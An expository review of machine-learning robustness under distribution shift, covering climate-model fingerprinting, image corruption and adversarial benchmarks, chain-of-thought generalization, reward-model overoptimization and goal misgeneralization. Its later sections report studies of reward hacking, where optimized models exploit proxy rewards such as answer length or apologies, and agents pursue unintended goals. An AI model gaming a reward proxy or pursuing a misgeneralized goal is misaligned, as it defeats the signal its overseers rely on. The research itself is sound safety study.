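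Testing on climate models left out of training can reveal errors that differ between models, but not an error that they all share. Because a shared error doesn't vary between models, the anchor penalty can't respond to it either, just as it can't respond to a proxy that equals its target throughout training. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help. Székely and colleagues explicitly assume that the training models are representative of all climate models and that the physical relations stay the same over time.

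*Lacking oceanic-driven internal multidecadal climate variability is compensated by forced variability* (2025) argues that there is such an error. The study removed the effect of carbon dioxide and measured how much of the Earth's surface varied together with global temperature over several decades. The share was 45% in observations, 65% in the models, and 35% in the models' internal variability alone. In observations, the share was higher over oceans (50%) than over land (31%), while in the models the two were about equal.

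The paper concludes that the models have too little variability from the oceans, and that variability from outside influences makes up for it. If so, a model's total variability could look realistic even if both parts were wrong. Standard fingerprinting studies subtract the estimated response from the observations and check whether the remainder is consistent with simulated internal variability. This check might miss errors that compensate for each other. The evidence is inconclusive, because the figures for the models have a margin of about 15 percentage points and nobody can directly separate the observed variability into its parts.

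An anchor based on the models' internal variability would then represent ocean variability poorly. A larger γ would cover the missing variability if it had the same pattern as the simulated variability, but would increase the error if the pattern were different, as in the second row of the table for two regions. Sippel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not improve robustness if the models collectively misrepresent the patterns of variability, although they saw no sign of a fundamental problem in earlier comparisons with observations.

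Climate models may also share errors in their forced response. The anchor fingerprint of Sippel and colleagues gives negative weights to parts of the eastern Pacific, the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic, which have warmed less than most other regions since 1980 or have cooled. If internal variability reduced their warming, the negative weights correctly adjust for it. If the models instead exaggerate how strongly greenhouse gases warm these regions, the same weights make the estimate of forced warming too high, as in the third row of that table.

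This probably matters little for the global trend, since methods with quite different weights all gave about 0.8°C. It matters more for regional patterns. Wills and colleagues found that the estimates from observations matched the climate models on large-scale features but also differed in ways that may reflect responses the models simulate badly. It is still hard to tell how much of the past change in the North Atlantic was forced.

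Comparing estimates across many simulated runs does not resolve this. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) applies each method to every run in a large collection of simulations and uses the spread of the estimates to measure sensitivity to internal variability. A method's estimates could vary little across runs and still be wrong about the real climate if all the simulations lacked an ocean pattern that occurs in it. Better ocean measurements or models with different physics could supply that pattern.

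## How deep networks lose accuracy as the shift grows

The anchor regression theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and developers train most of them without an anchor penalty. But these networks may still show a similar pattern, staying accurate under the sizes and kinds of change that occurred in training and failing under others. Researchers can test this more directly than they can study shifts between hospitals or climates, because they can distort an image by a chosen amount or control which examples a network learns from.

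### Distortions of increasing strength

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which was the standard benchmark for years. It adds noise, blur and other common corruptions, at five levels of severity, to photos from the ImageNet collection. Networks at the time were trained on clean ImageNet photos, so the corruptions were new to them. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that newer networks were hardly more robust than older ones, relative to their accuracy on clean photos.

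Newer networks learn from images gathered across the web, many of which are already blurred or noisy. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other photos. Networks sort the distorted pictures into 16 categories, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of a large network trained on web images and then on ImageNet. The last column shows the same network after it was also trained on the distortions.

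| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5, after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other photos | 89% | 72% | 36% | 14% | 15% | 48% |
| Redrawn in vertical lines | 80% | 70% | 51% | 36% | 19% | 90% |
| Displaced strips and colours | 96% | 86% | 64% | 56% | 47% | 93% |
| Light and dark squares | 100% | 98% | 95% | 91% | 57% | 93% |

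Accuracy declines across levels partly because Li and colleagues set the levels so that either people or a mid-sized network would do no better than guessing at level 5. Strong distortion also destroys information, so any classifier would lose some accuracy.

The last column helps show whether accuracy fell because the distortion destroyed information or because it was unfamiliar to the network. With vertical lines at level 5, accuracy rose from 19% to 90% after training on the distortions, so most of the information was still there, but the network had not learned to use it before that training. Accuracy on the mosaic recovered only to 48%, which suggests that much of the information was gone.

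A model can have a high average score on such benchmarks without being robust. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that broad benchmarks can include many questions whose answers hardly change when the image is corrupted.

### Attacks larger than those in training

An *adversarial attack* makes the small change to an image that most increases the network's error. A common rule limits how much each pixel's value may change, for example by 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. *Adversarial training* trains the network on images attacked within this limit. Like distributionally robust optimization over a ball, it guards against changes in every direction up to a fixed size.

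This protection wears off quickly beyond the training limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports these results for a network trained with a limit of 8/255:

| Attack size | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 8/255 (as in training) | 53% |
| 16/255 | 18% |
| 32/255 | 1% |

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found an even steeper drop on small pictures of clothing. A network trained at an attack size of 0.1 was 73% accurate at that size but only 8% accurate at 0.2, worse than guessing among the ten categories.

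Larger attacks are harder for any network, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the training limit matters. A better test is to apply the same attack to networks trained with different limits. In the 2020 experiments on handwritten digits, a network trained with a limit of 0.4 using the paper's own method had about 60% accuracy under attacks of that size, at least twice the accuracy of a network trained in the usual way with a limit of 0.3.

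Training at a larger limit has a drawback, much as using a large γ does. *SORA* (2026) proposes a fast form of adversarial training and tests it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. Raising the training limit from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered photos from 88% to 68%. With one competing method, a network trained at 16/255 got every attacked image wrong. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) also found that existing methods did badly at this limit. Its own method improved accuracy under attacks of 8/255 as well as larger ones, so better training can reduce the drawback.

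### From one distortion to another

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared three networks with people on twelve kinds of image distortion, using almost 83,000 human trials. As the distortions got stronger, the networks' accuracy fell quickly and their mistakes became less like people's. A network trained on one distortion handled that distortion well but still failed badly on others.

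This looks like a robustness set that extends in some directions and not in others. But the boundary is less sharp than in the linear theorem, because networks can partly transfer what they learn to similar distortions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how close each test corruption was to the nearest augmentation (a deliberate alteration of training images) and found that closeness correlated strongly with accuracy.

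They then chose new corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C. Several augmentation methods that had done well on ImageNet-C were much less effective on these, so part of the apparent progress on the benchmark came from augmentations that happened to resemble its corruptions.

### Removing test-like images from the training data

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of examples on the web. It recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet do. This may be because CLIP learned something general about objects, or because its training data already contained many sketches and paintings.

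In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP's accuracy depended on similarity to the training data. CLIP correctly classified 35% of test sketches without a close match in training and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. They then removed about 8.3 million training images that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet photo was, and retrained CLIP.

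CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell only from 50% to 45%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photos, would be expected to reach about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

However, a training set stripped of dog sketches that resemble a test image can still contain cat sketches, from which a network can learn what sketches look like. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) that at least 6.4% of the images in the most thoroughly pruned version of the 2023 data were still *renditions*, such as drawings and paintings. They trained a classifier to tell renditions from natural images and used it to build training sets with known contents. Each set in the table contains about 57 million images.

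| Training images | Accuracy, natural images | Accuracy, renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Networks trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as networks trained with them, though slightly more accurate on natural images. Adding more natural images did not close the gap. Across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, networks trained only on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of networks trained on random web images on most rendition tests.

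The 2024 results challenge the group's earlier conclusion, but they still show that some of what networks learn carries over to kinds of images they did not train on. An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. Networks trained on many natural images also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

### Unfamiliar chains of reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters so that they could control how far a test is from the training data. The models learned two operations. Substitution replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Rotation moves the first letter to the end,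 so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

The models solved familiar combinations of two operations perfectly. But when training included every combination except rotation followed by rotation, they got only 0.01% of the rotation-rotation problems right. They wrote the intermediate step correctly and then gave a wrong answer, apparently because they continued as they would for the most similar combination from training. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. Adding examples of a new combination, amounting to about 0.015% of the data, was enough for a model to learn it quickly.

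In another test, models that had learned the two operations in one order were asked to apply them in the opposite order. Their final answers were always right, because both orders produce the same string, but their intermediate steps were always wrong. Someone who checked only the answers would not notice that the models were not following the requested order.

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues also trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned existing ones with 8 and 14 billion, and they found similar trends, which weakens the objection about size. Goedecke also argues that applying a fixed list of operations is computation rather than reasoning, since it never requires a model to choose between approaches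 or abandon a bad one. That objection still applies to the larger models, as does the complaint that the study doesn't compare the models with people, who also reason worse outside their own field.

More recent work found much better results on a similar task. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to apply five operations to strings of symbols. They tested it on chains of up to nine steps:

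| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step chains, with intermediate steps | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three-step chains, answers only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |
| Single steps only | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |

They also prove a bound that helps explain why long chains can work. The error on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps, and the constant doesn't depend on the number of steps. A chain that never occurred in training can therefore have a low error if all its steps are familiar.

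Accuracy doesn't seem to depend only on whether the steps are familiar, though. If each step had the same chance of error in long chains as in short ones, an accuracy of 99.3% on three steps would imply about 98% on nine, well above the actual 79%. One possible reason is that the model writes out the operations still to be done, and at the start of a nine-step chain this list is longer than any in training. In a related test with seven steps, however, accuracy fell from 85% to 68% when the model no longer recorded the remaining operations and the full input at each step.

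### New combinations and new skills

Experiments with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also suggest that new combinations of familiar skills are easier than new skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. Compared with training on single problems, this raised accuracy from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write simulations of bouncing objects. It solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined its skills in new ways, but almost none that involved new kinds of motion.

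*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found a similar limit. Training on a one-dimensional way of organising data did not transfer well to a multi-dimensional version, which required an operation the model had not learned.

In the linear theorem, the robustness set automatically includes combinations of the training shifts, up to a certain size. Language models, however, sometimes have to learn how to combine skills they already have. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked only if the model had already trained on two-part examples. Knowing how to solve each part separately was not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills usually failed on problems that required both.

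Other results are more favourable. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) first taught a small model individual skills, then used reinforcement learning to combine them. The model solved 37% of problems with unseen combinations, compared with 10% for one trained directly on worked examples of combined problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training helped with more numbers and with unfamiliar calculation structures, but some of these structures remained difficult throughout. What transfers seems to depend on the task and on how the model was first taught, so nobody can yet predict which combinations a model will handle.

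### Accuracy on the line and gains from scale

Other research suggests that improving accuracy on familiar data also improves robustness. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data, including satellite images and wildlife photos. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on shifted data too, and the relation was nearly linear. It held across different architectures, training times and amounts of training data.

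This is consistent with the evidence that accuracy falls outside the training range, because the line compares different models under one shift. A model can be more accurate than others under that shift and still do much worse than it does on familiar data. The finding is, however, evidence against the idea that models usually gain accuracy in training by relying on patterns that fail elsewhere.

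The relation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions and for classifying tissue samples. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) found that models trained on images with captions lie on a different line from models trained on images alone. When both kinds of model were included, accuracy on familiar images did not predict accuracy on a set of especially difficult photos. A measure of how serious a model's mistakes were on familiar images predicted accuracy on those photos much better. Confusing a dog with a car, for example, is a more serious mistake than confusing it with a wolf.

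*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy under shift can become negative if training labels contain errors and the data include irrelevant features. This can also happen without label errors. In the dosing example, least squares is more accurate than the causal coefficient in training but much less accurate under a large shift. A proxy that fits the training data perfectly would also look best if judged by accuracy in training.

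Larger models and datasets have nevertheless brought big gains. On LAION-C, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averages 20% accuracy, while the best large vision network reaches 67.5%. The best human scores average 55% and typical ones 47%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, reach 54% and 50%. In 2018, people were far ahead of networks on distorted images.

But the networks still make quite different mistakes from people. When stickers cover almost the whole object, some networks apparently identify it from the visible background. The background is then a proxy for the object, and would presumably mislead the network if the object appeared in an unusual place.

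It is harder to say how well the strongest models of 2026 handle large shifts. The 2026 experiments on combining skills and lengthening chains used open models with up to 30 billion parameters, and the work on adversarial training used small image datasets. As Zhao and colleagues note, developers of commercial models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't measure how far a test lies from it. A commercial model's success on a difficult problem could therefore reflect either generalization or broader training data. A score near zero for a small model in 2025 is also weak evidence about what the largest models can do now.

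### Why shifts have no single size

All these experiments need a way to compare the sizes of shifts, and each uses a different one. In anchor regression, the training shifts provide a unit of measurement for each direction they span, but the damage a shift does still depends on the predictor. In the hospital examples, a weight of 1 was safe against shifts in the dose but not in the severity of illness, and the reverse was true for a weight of 3, so neither shift is larger for every predictor. Comparing shifts is even harder for deep networks, because their sensitivity to a change also varies from one input to the next.

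General measures of distance between distributions often miss differences that affect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues prove that test error exceeds training error by at most a multiple of the total variation distance, plus a term for sampling error. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It equals 1 whenever the test problems never occur in training, whether they combine known operations in new ways or use entirely new ones. The bound then allows complete failure in both cases, but the models' answers were closer to correct for new combinations, with an average edit distance of 0.13 compared with 0.30 for new operations.

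Li and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to argue that LAION-C is further from web images than ImageNet-C is. They searched the web data for similar distortions, compared the accuracy of many models, and calculated a distance between the features that a CLIP network extracts from each set of images. That distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of distance for designing a hard benchmark, but it can't be used to test whether accuracy falls with distance, because accuracy would then fall by definition.

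Distances based on a network's features avoid this circularity, but they depend on the choice of network and comparison. The 2023 study of CLIP removed the images nearest to each test sketch, yet millions of other renditions remained. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 networks on radar images and measured what share of the test data looked familiar in each network's features. This share correlated significantly with accuracy in only one of four datasets.

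## Experiments that push a proxy beyond its training range

Machine-learning researchers can deliberately make a proxy diverge from its target and measure both. In one kind of experiment, they optimize a learned score harder and harder while a second model supplies the true reward. In the other, they train an agent in environments where two goals coincide, then test it where the goals differ.

### Gold and proxy rewards

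To make a language model more helpful, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that score highly. The score is a proxy for what people want, and having people check it at every stage would be very expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a large reward model. This *gold* reward model has 6 billion parameters, and its scores count as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways:

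- *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
- Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

They measured distance from the original model by the KL divergence and wrote d for its square root. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

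As d grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the average gold reward rose and then fell. One formula fits each method, with constants α and β that depend on the proxy. The other rows follow from the formulas:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
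| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

The decline was regular enough to forecast. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

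These curves are averages, and results for single questions can look quite different. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model, which scored the pothole above the sponge, is itself only a stand-in for human judgment, and the experiment doesn't measure the gap between the two.

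### What moves the peak

Larger proxy models gave a higher peak. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so the improvement came from a smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as much data clearly helped, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold reward, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

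In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest gold reward was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The fit with √log M was clearly better than the fit with log M only for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

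Their theoretical model explains why progress is so slow. Suppose answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the best strategy is to pick the top answer among those 2M, whose reward exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log 2M). By a separate argument, the gain is at most σ√(2K) at a KL divergence of K. The useful KL divergence should therefore grow only with log M. Squaring the number of comparisons doubles it and raises the possible gain by about 41%.

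The good fit is stronger evidence for the formula than for the explanation behind it. Real reward models do learn something about answers outside their training data, and Aouad and colleagues tested theirs on new questions. The theory also explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls.

### Why the gold reward falls

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would slow the rise in gold reward but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, and suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and optimization then produces answers that are far too long. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

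This reading is plausible, but the curves alone don't establish it. Best-of-n selects among answers the original model could already give, so it only changes how common they are. Kwa and colleagues showed that selection can also stop helping when the proxy's errors are larger for some kinds of answer than for others.

The proxies also made informative errors in training. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that error through larger size or more data. A developer could therefore expect a proxy with a large error to fail early, but would have no such warning with a proxy that made no errors in training.

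### Remedies for overoptimization

The simplest remedy is a penalty on the KL divergence. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. The model did not move as far, but its gold reward at any given distance was no higher. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. In the 2024 study of methods without a reward model, correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

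*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested another approach, combining several reward models, with gold and proxy rewards. One can optimize the models' average score or, more cautiously, the lowest score any of them gives. Both methods rely on the models making different mistakes. If every model had learned to reward apologies, even the lowest score for an apologetic answer would be too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also notes that optimization can lead towards exactly the answers that a reward model scores unreliably.

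Retraining deals with this more directly. After each round of optimization, developers collect comparisons of the new model's answers and train a new reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence if each round restarted from the original language model.

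Training on the comparisons from all four rounds worked best. Training on only the newest ones also prevented the collapse, even though there were no more of them than in the first round. This suggests that where the comparisons come from matters, not just how many there are.

The other results of Wolf and colleagues were less encouraging:

- Averaging the scores of the reward models from successive rounds was no clear improvement over using the latest one, when each had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, combining them helped much more.
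- Language models that continued from the previous round, instead of restarting, often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. With one such method, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.
- Improvements became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four with every method.

Gao and colleagues had derived a more optimistic formula for retraining. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in successive rounds add up, k rounds raise the gold reward at distance d by βd log k. The gold reward then peaks at k times the distance, and the peak is k times as high. Wolf and colleagues did not test this directly, since their best method restarted each round, but their diminishing gains suggest that four rounds won't reliably produce a fourfold improvement.

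A little information about the true reward may also help. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several models and sets their weights using a few answers with known gold rewards. This resembles choosing γ with a few patients from a new hospital. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead uses the language model's internal activity to update the reward model during optimization.

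### A coin that moves

In the second group of experiments, the reward is correct, but the agent may still learn the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When they moved it to a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another test, they made the wall at the end passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its behaviour fitted the goal of moving right better than the goal of reaching the wall.

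A success rate can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the first agent avoided obstacles better.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and raising the percentage reduced it further.

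Changing 2% of the levels looks like adding a missing shift direction, the coin's distance from the end of the level. In the original training, this distance was always zero, so moving right and going to the coin earned the same rewards. After the change, the distance varied and the two goals earned different rewards.

The comparison with anchor regression is loose, though. If D is 1 in 2% of levels and 0 in the rest, the theorem requires a γ of about 50 to cover a shift to D = 1. The agents handled the shift with ordinary training, which corresponds to γ = 1. One reason is that an agent can see the coin and go to it in every level without doing worse in any of them, whereas a linear predictor usually has to give up accuracy in one environment to gain it in another. Least squares would also find the right weights from the slightest variation in D if it had the coin's exact position and there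 were no noise. The changed training levels also had coins in random places, as in the test, so the test made the shift more common but no larger.

### When the deciding levels are rare

Even if any variation in D is enough in principle, changing one level in a million may not be enough in practice. Training stops when the agent is nearly optimal, and an agent can be nearly optimal while still failing in very rare levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. If the best possible reward is 1 and the two goals conflict in a share p of levels, pursuing the wrong goal lowers average reward by at most p. Training that tolerates a shortfall of p may therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal.

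They varied this share from 0.001% to 10% in three maze tasks. Ordinary training needed about 10% in two of them and 1% in the third, so the 2% that helped in CoinRun isn't a general rule.

The proposed remedy is to train on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the one the agent gets. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret exactly where the goals conflict, so the method trains it on those levels more often. Like the CVaR penalty, this gives more weight to the cases the current solution handles worst. The strongest version, which also created variations of difficult levels and had access to the best possible reward, worked in all three tasks at every share above zero.

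With more realistic estimates of regret, the results were mixed. In a task with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the maximum possible reward was wrong. When the share was exactly zero, the method worked only if its random changes could produce levels where the goals conflict. It also needs correct rewards in those levels, and a designer who never thought of such levels may not have provided them.

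### Learned goals in new settings

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a similar failure into language models. They put the label A or B before multiple-choice questions. They first taught a model with 1 billion parameters to imitate two characters about equally often. One answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while the other does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

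The model could still answer these questions, but training had selected the character that refuses. The same pattern appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Because the researchers created the two characters themselves, these rates show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in normal training.

A second version used labels for the years 2024 to 2027. Training on questions from 2025 improved performance for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. With such a model, repeated retraining, which helped Wolf and colleagues, would therefore always lag a year behind.

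Without such a set-up, it is hard to guess which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that 108 maze agents with various training histories tended instead to choose objects with the same shape as their training goal. Preferences from a first stage of training often survived a second stage with another goal.

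However, the choices were far from random. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices between pairs of objects to score each object, and the scores predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. They also developed a simple model that predicts such preferences from the training history.

### Too large a shift, or a new kind

A shift is too large if training included only smaller versions of it, and of a new kind if training included no version of it. A stronger penalty can help only with shifts that are too large. To tell the two apart, a study has to vary the size of a shift without changing its kind, or the reverse. Of the dozen or so experiments on overoptimization and learned goals discussed here, only three do this reasonably well.

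The reward experiments don't distinguish a larger shift of a familiar kind from a new kind of shift. As the KL divergence grows, answers may become longer versions of familiar ones or acquire features absent from the reward model's training data, and the curve looks the same in both cases. The KL divergence also isn't a consistent measure of size, since reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. The character and colour experiments change only the kind of situation and don't vary the size of the shift.

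Some variation in the goal's position during training was enough for agents to find it outside that range in one game but not in another. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed the coin in CoinRun anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training. The agents then found it anywhere in the level, up to five times as far from the end as in training. Langosco and colleagues similarly placed a piece of cheese within a region in one corner of a maze. Enlarging the region helped, but the agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

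In the third experiment, Shah and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks than some had been trained on. The agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and could also collect shields, which protected against monsters but earned no reward. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps and tested on 200 kept collecting shields after they had destroyed all the monsters, and so got fewer apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, so length alone was probably not the problem. The longer training episodes included periods without monsters, which the 25-step episodes almost never did. The comparison isn't perfect, since going from 25 steps to 200 is also a larger extension than going from 100 to 200.

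Another of their tests comes close to separating the two. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about sums with two unknown numbers. In each, the model asks for the unknowns and then gives the answer. Gopher also handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked unnecessary questions, such as what 6 is. Of the sums tested, those without unknowns are the only ones that need no question, and they are also the furthest from the examples. Sums with four unknowns would be equally far away but still require questions, so testing them would help to show whether Gopher failed because of the distance or because no question was needed.
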